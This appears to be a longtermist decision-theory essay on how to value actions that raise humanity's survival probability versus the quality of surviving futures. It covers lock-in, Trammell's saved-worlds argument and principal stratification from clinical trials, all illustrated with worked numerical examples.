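One problem with fussy views is that they favour giving up a guaranteed utopia for a tiny chance of something better. There are about 10^22 reachable stars, so classical utilitarianism would trade a society that flourishes only in our solar system for a chance just above one in 10^22 of an ideal society around all of them. In the symposium that Tremlett hosted, MacAskill considered this classical utilitarianism's most serious problem. It seemed to him a bad trade even to give up a guaranteed utopia for a 10% chance of one twenty times the size and a 90% chance of extinction,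 although he thought the views that avoid these gambles have serious problems too. Anyone who trusts these intuitions should think that many surviving futures are close to the best, and should put K_b well above 10%.

An evaluator who is unsure which view is right might average them. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, the solar-system utopia is worth 0.0001 on a view without limits and 0.8 on each of two views with limits. With equal confidence in all three, the average is about 0.53. This calculation assumes that the three views agree on how much is at stake between extinction and the best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject that assumption because it implies that the unlimited view should have lost nearly all its influence on our choices in the 1920s, when astronomers learned that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. The methods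 they find more plausible give the unlimited view more weight, which lowers the average. Evaluators who agree about what will happen can therefore give the utopia scores ranging from almost nothing to more than half.

### Whether people would aim for the best futures

Even a very narrow target can be easy to hit if people aim at it. Almost no way of shaping metal produces an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers whether future people might likewise steer towards the best futures, either because most come to agree on what is good or because the few who get it right can bargain with everyone else.

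The case for agreement is that people with very different worldviews already value health, wealth and freedom, and that attitudes to slavery and to women have improved. Forethought replies that people agree mostly on means. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter both want to cure disease, but they would design different kinds of minds once technology let them. People who want similar things now may therefore want very different things as technology gives them more options.

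Superintelligent advisers might bring people back into moral agreement, since many moral disputes rest on factual mistakes or bad reasoning that such advisers could correct. Forethought doubts this, whether or not there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. If there are, they would probably seem alien to most people, who might ignore them or avoid learning them. If there aren't, people who start from different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. Even two converts to classical utilitarianism would still have to agree on which of countless possible experiences are best. The second argument is stronger than the first, because nobody knows how strange the moral truth would seem or how persuasive a superintelligence could make it.

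Wealth might also make people more generous, because they run out of things to buy for themselves, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Some selfish desires may also have no limit, such as wanting more galaxies than a rival.

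Forethought considers bargaining the most likely route to a mostly great future. If most people want a pleasant utopia near home and a minority want to fill the universe with happy lives, the majority can have the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and both get nearly everything they want. Bargaining works much less well between groups that all want as many resources as possible for incompatible purposes, so the correct view's starting share matters a great deal there. Forethought's rough guess is that if 1 person in N is altruistic, altruists will make up about 10 in N of the people who value each extra unit of resources as much as the last. If one person in a hundred is altruistic, altruists would therefore be about a tenth of that group. If they also held the correct view and had as many resources per person as the rest of the group, about a tenth of the group's resources would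 go to the best uses.

Bargaining also allows extortion. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless he gives her what she wants. On views that weigh suffering heavily, most of the future's value could be lost if people carried out even a small number of such threats. And if only a few people hold power, there may be nobody among them to bargain for the right moral view.

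MacAskill's estimate of K_b has changed substantially in response to these arguments. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he put the expected value of surviving futures at less than 1% of what it could be. Some of the arguments for convergence and trade raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and after a closer look he settled on 5% to 10%. An extra percentage point of survival is worth 0.0001 of the best feasible future if K_b is 1% and 0.001 if it is 10%, so an evaluator should try several values of K_b.

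### Four ways to change the curve

Once there is a figure for K_b, the evaluator needs to know how an action changes it. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, draws the value of humanity at each moment as a curve over time, so that the area under the curve is the total value of the future. K is the expected size of that area if humanity survives. Ord identifies four simple ways to alter the curve:

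- An advancement shifts it to the left, so humanity reaches every later stage a little sooner.
- A speed-up compresses it horizontally, so the head start keeps growing.
- A gain lifts the whole curve by a fixed amount.
- An enhancement raises every point on it by the same proportion.

Suppose, with invented figures, that humanity's value per year rises steadily from 10 today to 110 at the end. The average is 60, so a future of 1,000 years is worth 60,000 in total and one of 10,000 years is worth 600,000. The four changes then add:

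| Change | Future of 1,000 years | Future of 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement of one year | +100 | +100 |
| Speed-up of 1% | +500 | +5,000 |
| Gain of 1 per year | +1,000 | +10,000 |
| Enhancement of 1% | +600 | +6,000 |

The advancement adds (110 − 10) × 1 = 100 in both columns because it swaps one year at today's level for one more year at the final level, however long the future lasts. The value of the other three grows with the length of the future. If humanity reached levels of value ten times as high, the enhancement would be worth ten times as much, but the gain would be worth the same.

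These figures assume that the end comes at a fixed date, as it would if the dying sun ended civilisation. If civilisation ends when it invents something fatal, faster progress also brings the end closer. The one-year advancement then reduces the future's value by about 10, because humanity loses a year at today's level and gains nothing. The speed-up reduces it by about 594 in the shorter future. Ord concludes that general progress doesn't reliably improve the long-run future unless it also lowers risk or advances some things, such as wisdom or defensive technology, faster than others.

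Ord's framework supports two of Beckstead's comparisons. An enhancement is worth as much as an equal proportional rise in the chance of survival, so making every surviving future 1.25% better is worth as much as raising that chance from 80% to 81%. An advancement is worth far less. If the future lasts a million years, most of them at a high, steady level of value, moving everything forward by a year is worth only as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival.

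An enhancement must also be something that would never have happened otherwise. Ord's example is the agricultural revolution, which looks like an enormous speed-up but happened independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever started it first probably only made it happen earlier. Similarly, if a later generation would have passed laws protecting digital minds anyway, a campaign for those laws now improves only the years in between. Ord thinks the most convincing enhancements are improvements to humanity's values made before those values become locked in. Work on existential risk meets this condition more easily, since an existential catastrophe is by definition irreversible, or nearly so.

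### How long a change lasts

Persistence is the hardest of the three inputs to estimate, and it can matter more than the size of the change. If humanity has a million years ahead of it at a constant level of value, a 1% improvement that lasts a century raises K by only 0.0001%. If the improvement instead loses half its strength every thousand years, it is equivalent to about 1,440 years at full strength, and K rises by about 0.0014%. Ord suggests calling a change lasting if its effect continues for at least a tenth of humanity's future. In this example that is 100,000 years, far longer than any law, religion or state has lasted.

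Mogensen raised this problem in the symposium. Extinction is permanent, and survival is also stable if humanity gets through a dangerous period into a safe one. Changes to values and institutions seemed to him far more likely to fade, unless some event locks them in. He asked MacAskill whether the case for better futures depends on expecting such an event soon.

MacAskill replied that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction, especially if extinction means passing a point of no return for all intelligent life from Earth. He thought most of the long-term effects of today's choices would be indirect, through their influence on a later lock-in. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in, though he said he hadn't thought about it much and that much depends on what lock-in means. Neither gave a probability for lock-in. MacAskill put the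 chance of passing that point of no return at 1% to 5%, so "quite a bit more likely" could still mean a chance of lock-in well under 50%.

*Beyond Existential Risk* describes two ways that lock-in could happen. In the first, people or AI systems use advanced AI to enforce a constitution forever. Human officials die and their successors reinterpret the rules, but a digital enforcer could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places, and compare itself with the original to check that its goals haven't drifted.

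The second is the settlement of space. Star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, because the distances are enormous, faraway targets are hard to hit, and defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wants. If so, whoever first settles a system could hold it indefinitely, and the first division of space would also determine which values govern each part.

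Temporary power can lead to either kind of lock-in. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a dictator who is secure for only ten years but uses that time to secure another twenty. If advanced AI arrives within those twenty years, the regime can make itself permanent.

Both mechanisms depend on technology that nobody has built. An AI enforcer would have to keep its goals stable and defeat every rival, including other AI systems. The argument about star systems rests on guesses about future weapons, and MacAskill and Assadi claim only that it is plausible. They do show that we shouldn't assume values will keep drifting just because they always have.

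The belief that only extinction has lasting effects can't justify work on existential risk in general. It implies that the effects of a dictatorship would fade too, so preventing one would have no lasting value. MacAskill and Assadi add that an AI takeover wouldn't end civilisation of human origin, even if it killed every human, so this belief gives no reason to work on AI alignment either. Anyone who prioritises preventing AI takeover because its effects would last must accept that at least one kind of lock-in other than extinction is possible.

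### A 1% improvement with a 5% chance of lasting

Suppose an action would make surviving futures 1% better if the change lasts, and that it has a 5% chance of lasting. If it doesn't last, its effect on the long-run total is close to zero. Then:

K_x = K_b × (1 + 0.05 × 0.01) = 1.0005K_b

With a survival probability of 0.8 and a K_b of 0.1, K rises from 0.1 to 0.10005, and the trajectory impact is 0.8 × 0.00005 = 0.00004. Raising the chance of survival by 0.04 percentage points would be worth the same. This is true for any positive K_b, because the value of the improvement and the value of the extra survival are both proportional to K_b.

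It fails if "1%" means one percentage point of the best feasible future. The action would then raise K from 0.1 to 0.1005, and its trajectory impact would be 0.0004, ten times as large as if "1%" meant a relative increase in K. When K_b is low, an evaluator has to specify which meaning they intend.

The 5% is easier to examine in parts. Suppose there is a 25% chance that lock-in happens this century, a 40% chance that the change is still in place when it does, and a 50% chance that nobody else would have made the same change by then. Each probability is conditional on the ones before it, and their product is 5%. People who disagree about the 5% can then see whether they disagree about AI-enforced institutions, about politics or about what others would have done. People forget the last factor most often, and leaving it out here would double the estimate.

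Lock-in can also preserve mistakes. If the action has a further 2% chance of making the locked-in future 1% worse, the expected improvement falls from 0.05% to 0.03%.

### If surviving futures are bad on average

If K_b is negative, so that surviving futures are on average worse than extinction, raising the chance of survival does harm. With K_b at −0.1, raising P from 0.80 to 0.81 has an existential impact of −0.001. Raising K still helps, because it makes surviving futures less bad. With P at 0.80, raising K from −0.1 to −0.09 would add 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008.

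These figures set D at zero, but a catastrophe could be worse than that. If it is an AI takeover that produces great suffering, with D at −0.3, preventing it is still worthwhile, since reducing its probability by one percentage point gains 0.01 × (−0.1 + 0.3) = 0.002.

The main reason to expect a positive K_b is that many people want to create good things and very few want to create suffering for its own sake. Abundance would leave both groups with more to spend. Trade should also help, because if treating digital minds well costs little, even a small minority who care about them could pay everyone else to do it. Humans can feel terrible pain more easily than rapturous joy, but MacAskill and Assadi suggest this evolved because a few minutes can destroy an animal's chance of reproducing but can't improve it by nearly as much. Minds designed without that history might feel joy as intense as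 the worst pain.

Pessimists can reply that people can cause suffering without wanting to. Few farmers wish to hurt animals, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering from animal farming may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing of the last few centuries. The animals can't bargain or protest, and people could design digital workers never to complain. Threats are another danger, because a threat to create suffering works only if the victim believes the other side might carry it out.

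The sign of K_b also depends on how much suffering counts compared with happiness. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that, allowing for moral uncertainty, bad things should get roughly four to ten times as much weight as good ones. Suppose, for illustration, that future people use 90% of their resources to create good things and 10% to create equally intense bad ones. The net value is then 0.9 − (4 × 0.1) = 0.5 at a weight of four, but −0.1 at a weight of ten, and it turns negative once the weight exceeds nine. MacAskill expects bad things to be rarer than missed chances to create good ones, and he suspects that pursuing the best futures is usually a higher priority than preventing the worst, though he is far from certain.

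The most pessimistic results come from views on which goodness has a low upper limit but badness has none. One flourishing solar system would be close to the best possible future, while a civilisation that filled all 10^22 reachable star systems with torment would be more than 10^22 times as bad as that future is good. Even a tiny chance of such an outcome would make K_b negative. MacAskill and Assadi treat this as a problem for such views, since they might imply that we should promote extinction.

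The problem remains even if one has only partial confidence in such a view. In the example with three moral views, Moorhouse and MacAskill score the worst feasible future at −1 on two of them and −10,000 on the third, which has no lower limit. The simple average is about −3,334, so a 1-in-33,000 chance of that future would cancel a K_b of 0.1. This calculation relies on the same questionable assumption as before, that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is equal on all three views.

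## Separating real improvements from changes in which worlds survive

K is an average over the surviving futures, so it can change even when none of those futures does. An action that prevents a catastrophe adds futures to the group that survives. If these are worse than the futures that would have survived anyway, K falls, and the formula gives the action a negative trajectory impact even though it made no future worse.

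Several years before working on the SF model, the economist Philip Trammell pointed out in *Which World Gets Saved* (2018) that even if the future is very valuable on average, the extra futures we gain by preventing a particular catastrophe may not be. These are the saved worlds, the possible worlds that survive if we take an action but not under the baseline. We live in only one world, but we don't know which, so we have to average over all the worlds it might be. Neither MacAskill nor Ord had thought of this before Trammell discussed it with them.

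### The risk of war as a fuse

Trammell's example is about human psychology. Violence may keep declining until humanity is at peace forever, or some anger and impulsiveness may always remain and keep causing wars and mass torture. In the extreme case, the future is very good if people can become peaceful and very bad if they can't. The danger of world war then works like a fuse, "turning off the lights rather than letting the family burn". War is much more likely in the violent case, so it is more likely to end a very bad future than a very good one.

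An asteroid is as likely to hit a peaceful civilisation as a violent one, so deflecting asteroids saves worlds of average value. Preventing deliberate nuclear war mostly saves violent worlds. Suppose, with invented figures, that peaceful worlds have a probability of 70% and a value of 0.3, and violent worlds a probability of 30% and a value of −0.2. The average value is 0.15, so if asteroids are the only danger, removing one percentage point of risk raises expected value by 0.0015. If war is the only danger, and would end 1% of peaceful worlds and 20% of violent ones, then about nine in ten of the worlds lost would be violent. The lost worlds would have an average value of about −0.15, so removing one percentage point of this risk lowers expected value by about 0.0015.

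One reader objected that much of the danger of nuclear war comes from accidents, which could also happen to a peaceful civilisation. In the example, if about half the risk of war were accidental and equally high in both kinds of world, the good and bad worlds saved would cancel out. Trammell agreed that preventing nuclear war might then differ little from deflecting asteroids.

Another reader argued that a war today would be weak evidence of how people will behave centuries from now, because culture influences behaviour strongly and our methods for changing it are young. The reader compared giving Trammell's argument too much weight to letting a child keep a gun because an accident would prove that the child had always been reckless. Trammell accepted this as a good reason not to rely on the nuclear example, but the general argument doesn't depend on psychology. It applies whenever something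 affects both the chance of a catastrophe and the value of the future if none occurs.

If an action does nothing except prevent catastrophes, all its value comes from the worlds it saves. Every other world has the same value with or without the action, so it cancels out when we subtract one expected value from the other. We can therefore consider only the worlds where our own contribution makes the difference, though Lukas Gloor suggested in a comment on Trammell's essay that this might seem fishy. We don't have to find out whether the action really saved the world.

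Trammell also asks whether our own decision to reduce existential risk should count as evidence about the future, since a civilisation whose members fund safety research may be wiser than most. This evidence would raise K_x on the evidential reading but not on the causal one. Even on the causal reading, K_x can differ from K_b if the worlds the action saves are better or worse than average.

### When an action only saves worlds

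Suppose an action saves worlds with an average value of m and changes nothing else. Their total probability is P_x − P_b. With catastrophe worth zero, expected value rises from P_bK_b to

P_xK_x = P_bK_b + (P_x − P_b)m

To find the trajectory impact, P_x(K_x − K_b), we subtract P_xK_b from both sides:

P_x(K_x − K_b) = (P_x − P_b)(m − K_b)

The existential impact is still (P_x − P_b)K_b, and adding the trajectory impact gives (P_x − P_b)m, which is the action's actual value. The trajectory impact here only corrects the existential impact for valuing the saved worlds at K_b instead of m. The average value of surviving worlds has changed, but none of those worlds has become better or worse, so the trajectory impact isn't an improvement or a harm in the sense that *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests.

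In an example from Forethought, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a future worth 19% of the best feasible one, or badly run, with a future worth 1%. The risk of existential catastrophe is 2% in the well-run case and 38% in the badly run case, so the overall risk is 20%. If we learned that a catastrophe would have happened without our efforts, we could be 95% sure that we live in a badly run world, because 19 of the 20 percentage points of risk come from the badly run case. The average value of the worlds we might save is therefore 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%.

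Forethought compares this with the future's average value across both cases, 10%, and concludes that an extra percentage point of survival probability is about a fifth as valuable as it seemed. But K_b is an average over only the worlds that survive, and well-run worlds survive more often. They account for 49 of the 80 percentage points of survival probability, so K_b is (0.49 × 19% + 0.31 × 1%)/0.80, or about 12.0%. Using K_b in the formula therefore overstates the value of an extra percentage point by a factor of more than six.

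How large the error is depends on which worlds the action can reach. This table uses Forethought's figures to work out four ways of adding one percentage point of survival:

| Worlds saved | Share that is well run | Average value (m) | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Overall impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only badly run worlds | 0% | 1% | +0.00120 | −0.00110 | +0.00010 |
| One in 20 of all doomed worlds | 5% | 1.9% | +0.00120 | −0.00101 | +0.00019 |
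| Same mix as existing survivors | 61% | 12.0% | +0.00120 | 0 | +0.00120 |
| Only well-run worlds | 100% | 19% | +0.00120 | +0.00070 | +0.00190 |

All four actions have the same existential impact, but the last is worth 19 times as much as the first. A safety technique that only careful companies would adopt might save mostly well-run worlds. A safeguard that works even when companies and governments are careless would be closer to the second row, since most of the danger is in badly run worlds.

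Dividing the total differently doesn't solve the problem. In the second row, K falls only from 12.03% to 11.90%, so the interaction term is about −0.00001, and reversing the order changes the trajectory impact only from −0.00101 to −0.00100. The problem also remains when the action is small, because the ratio of trajectory impact to existential impact is m/K_b − 1 regardless of the size of P_x − P_b. An evaluator who assumes that a pure survival project has no trajectory impact and reports only its existential impact therefore makes the same proportional error for a tiny grant as for a large programme.

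### Why saved worlds might be better than average

Forethought's example assumes that danger and mediocrity have a common cause. Danger could instead share a cause with high value, and Forethought gives one way this might happen. Nobody knows how much an AI system could achieve with a given amount of computation if its algorithms were as efficient as possible. If the limit is very high, AI may reach dangerous abilities sooner, which makes a takeover more likely, but the same computation could create more value if we survive. Preventing a takeover would then disproportionately save worlds with very valuable futures.

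Suppose, with invented figures, that the efficiency limit is equally likely to be high or low. If it is high, the risk of takeover is 30% and surviving futures are worth 0.15. If it is low, the risk is 10% and surviving futures are worth 0.05. K_b is then about 0.094, but m is 0.125, so an extra point of survival is worth a third more than its existential impact. Forethought finds this argument weaker than the one about badly run worlds because it isn't clear how strongly the efficiency limit affects either the risk or the value. It acknowledges that this is debatable.

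Competition could have a similar effect. Rivalry between scientists, companies and countries has driven much of human progress, but it also makes AI more dangerous because each developer fears falling behind. A single world power might be safer than rival powers but produce a worse civilisation. If so, the worlds that need saving would be better than the safer ones.

This doesn't follow from history alone, since liberal competitive societies have succeeded partly because they are good at science and economic growth, and that advantage could disappear once technology is close to its limits. It also isn't obvious that today's competitive world is very good if animals count. And a single decision-maker might get every important question right or every one wrong, which is better on average than mixed results if value is the product of several factors. Still, rivalry's effect on the long-run future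 is too uncertain to assume that m is below K_b.

Much of the risk from AI may also come from technical facts that have little to do with how well run a society is, such as how hard it is to give AI systems the right goals. If all the risk came from such facts, m would be close to K_b. But an action saves a world only if the problem was solvable and nobody else was going to solve it. A well-run world would probably have solved it anyway, so even a purely technical problem is more likely to need our help in a badly run world.

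An evaluator can sometimes judge m from the way an action is supposed to work. Trammell notes that campaigns to widen people's moral concern could reduce the risk of war, but only if they first make people care more about others, so the worlds they save would be better than average. Stocking bunkers with canned food is an extreme example of the opposite, since it saves civilisation only after most of it is in ruins. One reader of the essay warned against approaches to AI safety that might produce an almost aligned AI, because surviving under one could be worse than not surviving.

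### Patients who die before the end of a trial

Medical statisticians have the same problem, which they call truncation by death, when patients die before a trial is over. *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* gives the example of people with severe knee arthritis who receive either surgery or another treatment. The researchers want to measure pain after a year, but surgery raises the risk of dying, and patients who die have no pain score. If frail patients feel more pain and are also more likely to die after surgery, the surviving surgical patients will report less pain on average than survivors in the other group, even if the operation did nothing for their knees.

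Randomly assigning treatments doesn't prevent this, because the treatment affects who is left to measure. Frangakis and Rubin (2002), in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference*, argued that the standard ways of adjusting for something that happens after treatment don't estimate causal effects. They proposed principal stratification, which groups patients by what would happen to them under each treatment. A patient who would live only if treated belongs to the same group whether or not doctors treat them. Because treatment can't change a patient's group, comparing treated and untreated patients within a group estimates a causal effect.

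Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, illustrates this with a hypothetical drug trial. The first four columns of this table give Rubin's figures, and the last shows what each group adds to the average quality of life if death scores zero:

| Patients | Share | Quality of life if treated | Quality of life if untreated | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
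| Live either way | 20% | 900 | 700 | +40 |
| Live only if treated | 40% | 600 | Dead | +240 |
| Live only if untreated | 20% | Dead | 800 | −160 |
| Die either way | 20% | Dead | Dead | 0 |

The drug raises survival from 40% to 60%. It also improves quality of life by 200 for the patients who would live either way, the only ones who have a quality of life in both cases. But the average quality of life among survivors is 700 with the drug and 750 without it, because the drug saves many sicker patients and kills some healthier ones. Researchers who compared only the survivors would conclude that the drug helps people live but makes their lives worse, which Rubin calls simply wrong.

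If we treat survival as P and quality of life as K, the formula gives an existential impact of 0.2 × 750 = +150 and a trajectory impact of 0.6 × (−50) = −30. The total of +120 matches the last column of the table, but the negative trajectory impact is misleading in the same way as the comparison of survivors.

Rubin objects to scoring death as zero because it requires us to know how to weigh a poor quality of life against being dead, which a weak 90-year-old and an Olympic athlete might do very differently. This objection matters less for existential risk, since a longtermist who compares survival work with trajectory work already has to decide how good each future is relative to catastrophe. Rubin's other worry does apply to existential risk. If all four groups were the same size, scoring death as zero would make the treatment's average effect zero, hiding a large benefit to the patients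 who live either way. This result would be especially misleading if doctors later gave the drug to healthier people, most of whom would live either way.

### The same four groups of worlds

We can sort possible worlds in the same way. Always-surviving worlds avoid catastrophe with or without the action. Saved worlds avoid it only with the action, and lost worlds only without it. Never-surviving worlds suffer a catastrophe in both cases. Let p_A, p_S and p_L be the probabilities of the always-surviving, saved and lost worlds. Always-surviving worlds have an average value of A_b under the baseline and A_x under the action. Saved worlds are worth m on average, and lost worlds would have been worth g. With catastrophe worth zero, the value of the action is:

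ΔEV_x = p_A(A_x − A_b) + p_S m − p_L g

The p_A term measures the improvement in worlds that would have survived anyway, which is what most people mean by improving the trajectory. The p_S term is the gain from worlds the action saves, and the p_L term is the loss from worlds it destroys. If catastrophe has nonzero value, we have to subtract that value from m and g, and add any change in the value of worlds that don't survive either way.

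We can't work out the size of these parts from P and K alone. P_b is p_A + p_L, and P_x is p_A + p_S. K_b averages the always-surviving and lost worlds, while K_x averages the always-surviving and saved worlds. This gives four equations for seven unknowns (three probabilities and four average values). In Forethought's example, P rises from 0.80 to 0.81 and K falls from 12.03% to 11.90%. The action might have saved worlds worth 1.9% and changed nothing else. Or it might have saved worlds worth 12.0% but made the always-surviving worlds worse by about 0.13 percentage points on average. The overall impact is +0.00019 in both cases, but in the second we would want to redesign the action to remove the side effect.

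An action can have zero existential impact while changing which worlds survive. Suppose slower AI development prevented some AI takeovers but also delayed defences against engineered pandemics. If it saved 5% of worlds, each worth 0.2, and lost another 5%, each worth 0.1, P wouldn't change. The formula would give an existential impact of zero and a trajectory impact of +0.005, although no surviving world had improved.

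If we assume that the action loses no worlds, p_L is zero, p_S is P_x − P_b and A_b equals K_b. That leaves only two unknowns, m and A_x, but they share a single equation:

P_xK_x = P_bA_x + (P_x − P_b)m

We still need an independent estimate of one to find the other. The assumption is also doubtful, because AI safety work can backfire. *Intermediate outcomes in randomized clinical trials* calls it controversial when the outcome is death, because a treatment may kill patients who would otherwise have lived.

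A wrong assumption can be worse than none. In the drug example, the drug kills some patients, and the true benefit to those who would live with or without it is +200. Rubin reports that the data, without further assumptions, put this benefit between −200 and +200. Assuming that the drug kills nobody narrows the range to between −150 and 0, which excludes the true value.

### Whether the groups are useful

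Statisticians disagree about principal stratification because nobody can observe which group a patient belongs to. A patient who took the drug and lived might or might not have lived without it. Even a huge trial that recorded every patient's outcome wouldn't settle this, because no patient is both treated and untreated. According to *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events*, the patients who would survive either way may be few or non-existent, which makes it unclear what role the effect on them should play in decisions. Estimating that effect also depends on assumptions about how a patient's outcomes with and without the drug are related, and no experiment could show those assumptions to be false.

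The statistician Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen made a similar complaint in a panel discussion (*University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*). The example was a vaccine's effect on the amount of HIV in people who would become infected with or without it, and Tchetgen Tchetgen said, "You have no idea who those individuals are." Devan Mehrotra, whose team had used the method for the main analysis of a landmark trial, defended it. In *Principal Stratification*, Pearl (2011) asks whether the method is a goal or only a tool.

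For existential risk, the effect on always-surviving worlds is a useful tool, but it can't be the whole answer. Trial statisticians focus on patients who would survive under either treatment because only those patients have a quality of life under both. Someone choosing an action for the long-run future, however, cares just as much about the worlds that the action saves or loses.

Almost any action slightly changes who is born and when people meet, so it could alter the luck on which survival depends, a problem that small trials don't face. If 80% of worlds survive with or without the action, and luck is independent between the two cases, then 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of worlds are saved and another 16% are lost, even though the action has done nothing useful. The saved and lost worlds would be equally good on average, so they would cancel in the total, but the number of worlds whose fate changes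 would be a misleading measure of how much the action matters. If survival is partly a matter of pure chance, there may be no fact about whether a particular world would have survived under the other action.

*Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* mentions an alternative called conditional separable effects, in which one imagines splitting a treatment into a component that affects survival and a component that affects quality, then changing only one of them. In the Strong World Government case, control of bioweapons affects survival, while authoritarian control of citizens lowers the value of the future. A treaty that controlled only bioweapons would have roughly the effect of the survival component alone. This is easier to think about than a hidden group of worlds, though in practice the same institutions may produce both effects.

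### Applying the formula to one type of world at a time

Rubin prefers to estimate the groups using facts about patients from before the treatment. In an extended version of the drug example, patients with a starting quality of life of around 800 survive either way. Those at around 500 survive only if treated, those at around 900 only if untreated, and those at around 300 not at all. Knowing the starting scores is enough to tell the groups apart and recover the whole table. Real measurements are never this informative, but they still help.

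Nobody can run a trial on civilisations, but an evaluator can sort worlds by features that the action doesn't affect, much as Kitagawa's method sorts people by age. Forethought's two types, well run and badly run, are a simple version. The evaluator estimates survival and value separately for each type, applies the formula within it, and adds up the results. If q_i is the probability of type i:

ΔEV_x = Σ q_i[(P_x,i − P_b,i)K_b,i + P_x,i(K_x,i − K_b,i)]

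Saving one in 20 doomed worlds raises the chance of survival from 98% to 98.1% in well-run worlds and from 62% to 63.9% in badly run ones. The existential impact is 0.5 × 0.001 × 0.19 for the well-run worlds and 0.5 × 0.019 × 0.01 for the badly run ones. Each comes to 0.000095, for a total of +0.00019. The trajectory impact is zero, as it should be for an action that only saves worlds.

Suppose the same action also raises the value of badly run worlds from 1% to 1.1%. Calculating by type gives a trajectory impact of 0.5 × 0.639 × 0.001, or about +0.00032. The ordinary formula gives −0.00069, because the change in which worlds survive lowers the average by more than the improvement raises it. Both methods give an overall impact of +0.00051, but only the calculation by type shows that the action made some surviving worlds better and none worse.

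The method needs more estimates than the ordinary formula, and it works only if the types capture most of what links risk with value. If the badly run worlds closest to disaster are also the worst of them, an action that changes which of them survive will still change K within that type, even if it makes none of them better. The types must also describe worlds as they would be without the action, so turning a badly run world into a well-run one counts as an improvement within the badly run type, not as a change in the types' probabilities.

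### When survival is unlikely

Trajectory work can be as worthwhile as survival work even when survival is unlikely. If P is 1%, doubling K gains as much as raising P to 2%. So someone who expects extinction with 99% probability could still work on trajectories if they found a way to make surviving futures many times better. But K then describes only the rare worlds that avoided the expected disaster, and these may be very unlike the world we expect to live in.

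If humanity survives even though AI development looked almost certain to end in extinction, something surprising has probably happened. Terrorists might have stopped AI development by attacking data centres, a small group might have used AI to seize power, or civilisation might have collapsed and lost most of its knowledge. The effects of a present-day project on the rights of digital minds are hard to predict in these worlds, because the trends and institutions the project relies on may be gone.

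Survival can even change what we should believe about morality. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 30% chance that humans are special in some way that makes them hard to imitate. If they are, the chance that animals matter as much as humans is 10%, and if they aren't, it is 80%, so the overall chance is 59%. Humanity survives only if nobody can build machines as intelligent as humans, and the probability of that is 9% if humans are special and 2% if they aren't. Humanity then has about a 4% chance of surviving, and humans are special in 66% of the surviving worlds. Among those worlds, the chance that animals matter as much as humans falls to 34%. A funder who used 59% to value a lasting improvement in the treatment of animals would overstate the importance of animals by almost three quarters.

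The surviving worlds may also differ greatly. Suppose humanity will go extinct if governments handle AI about as sensibly as we expect. It might survive because governments are unusually wise and respond to early warnings, or because they are unusually foolish and start a nuclear war that halts AI development. Giving governments more power over AI companies could improve the future in the first case and make it worse in the second. If it raises the value of the future by 0.02 in 60% of surviving worlds and lowers it by 0.02 in the other 40%, the average gain is only 0.004, and it would become a loss if the 60% fell slightly below 50%.

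We can picture possible worlds on a map, with the most likely near the centre and points of survival and extinction scattered across it. Each world shares the fate of the nearest point. If most worlds near the centre end in extinction, the surviving worlds are on islands that may be far apart. But the islands could also be close together. Someone who shares Colbourn's pessimism, and thinks that only a moratorium on AI development can save us, should expect the surviving worlds to have one. Those worlds would be unusual but fairly similar in that respect, and a funder could plan for what happens under a moratorium.

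The changes that make survival possible could also wipe out earlier improvements. If current policies lead to extinction, survival probably involves a major break with them, and a law passed today may not outlast that break. The improvement in the earlier example had a 5% chance of lasting. If that estimate assumed ordinary political continuity, and four in five surviving worlds go through an upheaval that erases the improvement, the chance falls to 1%.

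Survival work has less of this problem because it takes place in worlds that would otherwise be doomed, which for a pessimist are the ordinary ones. Suppose the risk in Forethought's example were 90% in well-run worlds and 99% in badly run ones, so that only 5.5% of worlds survived. K_b would be about 17.4%, because most surviving worlds would be well run. Doomed worlds would be worth 9.6% on average if we saved them, close to the 10% average for all worlds. Using K_b would still overstate existential impact by a factor of about 1.8, but the survival project would mostly affect worlds that the evaluator finds easier to understand.

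The argument also fails if survival is mainly a matter of luck. Suppose everything depends on the random seed used to initialize one AI system before training, and 1% of seeds lead to a safe system. The surviving worlds would have ordinary governments, companies and public opinion, and would differ from the doomed ones only in the seed. An improvement to institutions would be as likely to last as if survival had never been in doubt. A pessimist therefore has to ask why survival is unlikely before deciding how far to trust an estimate of K. Someone who blames technical bad luck can rely much more on present trends than someone who blames how governments and companies behave.

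## Judging when the split changes a decision

An evaluator who knows an action's overall impact can rank it without splitting that impact into existential and trajectory parts. Two grants that each raise the expected value of the future by 0.002 are equally good, even if one works only through survival and the other only through the quality of surviving futures. The split matters when somebody proposes to ignore one part, usually the trajectory impact because it is harder to estimate. Ignoring that part does no harm if the ranking stays the same.

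### The break-even rule

With catastrophe worth zero, an action x beats the baseline when P_xK_x is greater than P_bK_b. If K_b and P_x are positive, dividing both sides by P_xK_b gives:

K_x/K_b > P_b/P_x

An action that improves both survival and quality always passes this test, and one that worsens both always fails. The rule is useful when an action improves one at the expense of the other. This table, calculated from the rule, shows how much quality an extra percentage point of survival is worth at different starting points:

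| Starting survival probability | Largest fall in K worth accepting to gain one point of survival | Smallest rise in K that makes up for losing one point |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 11.1% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

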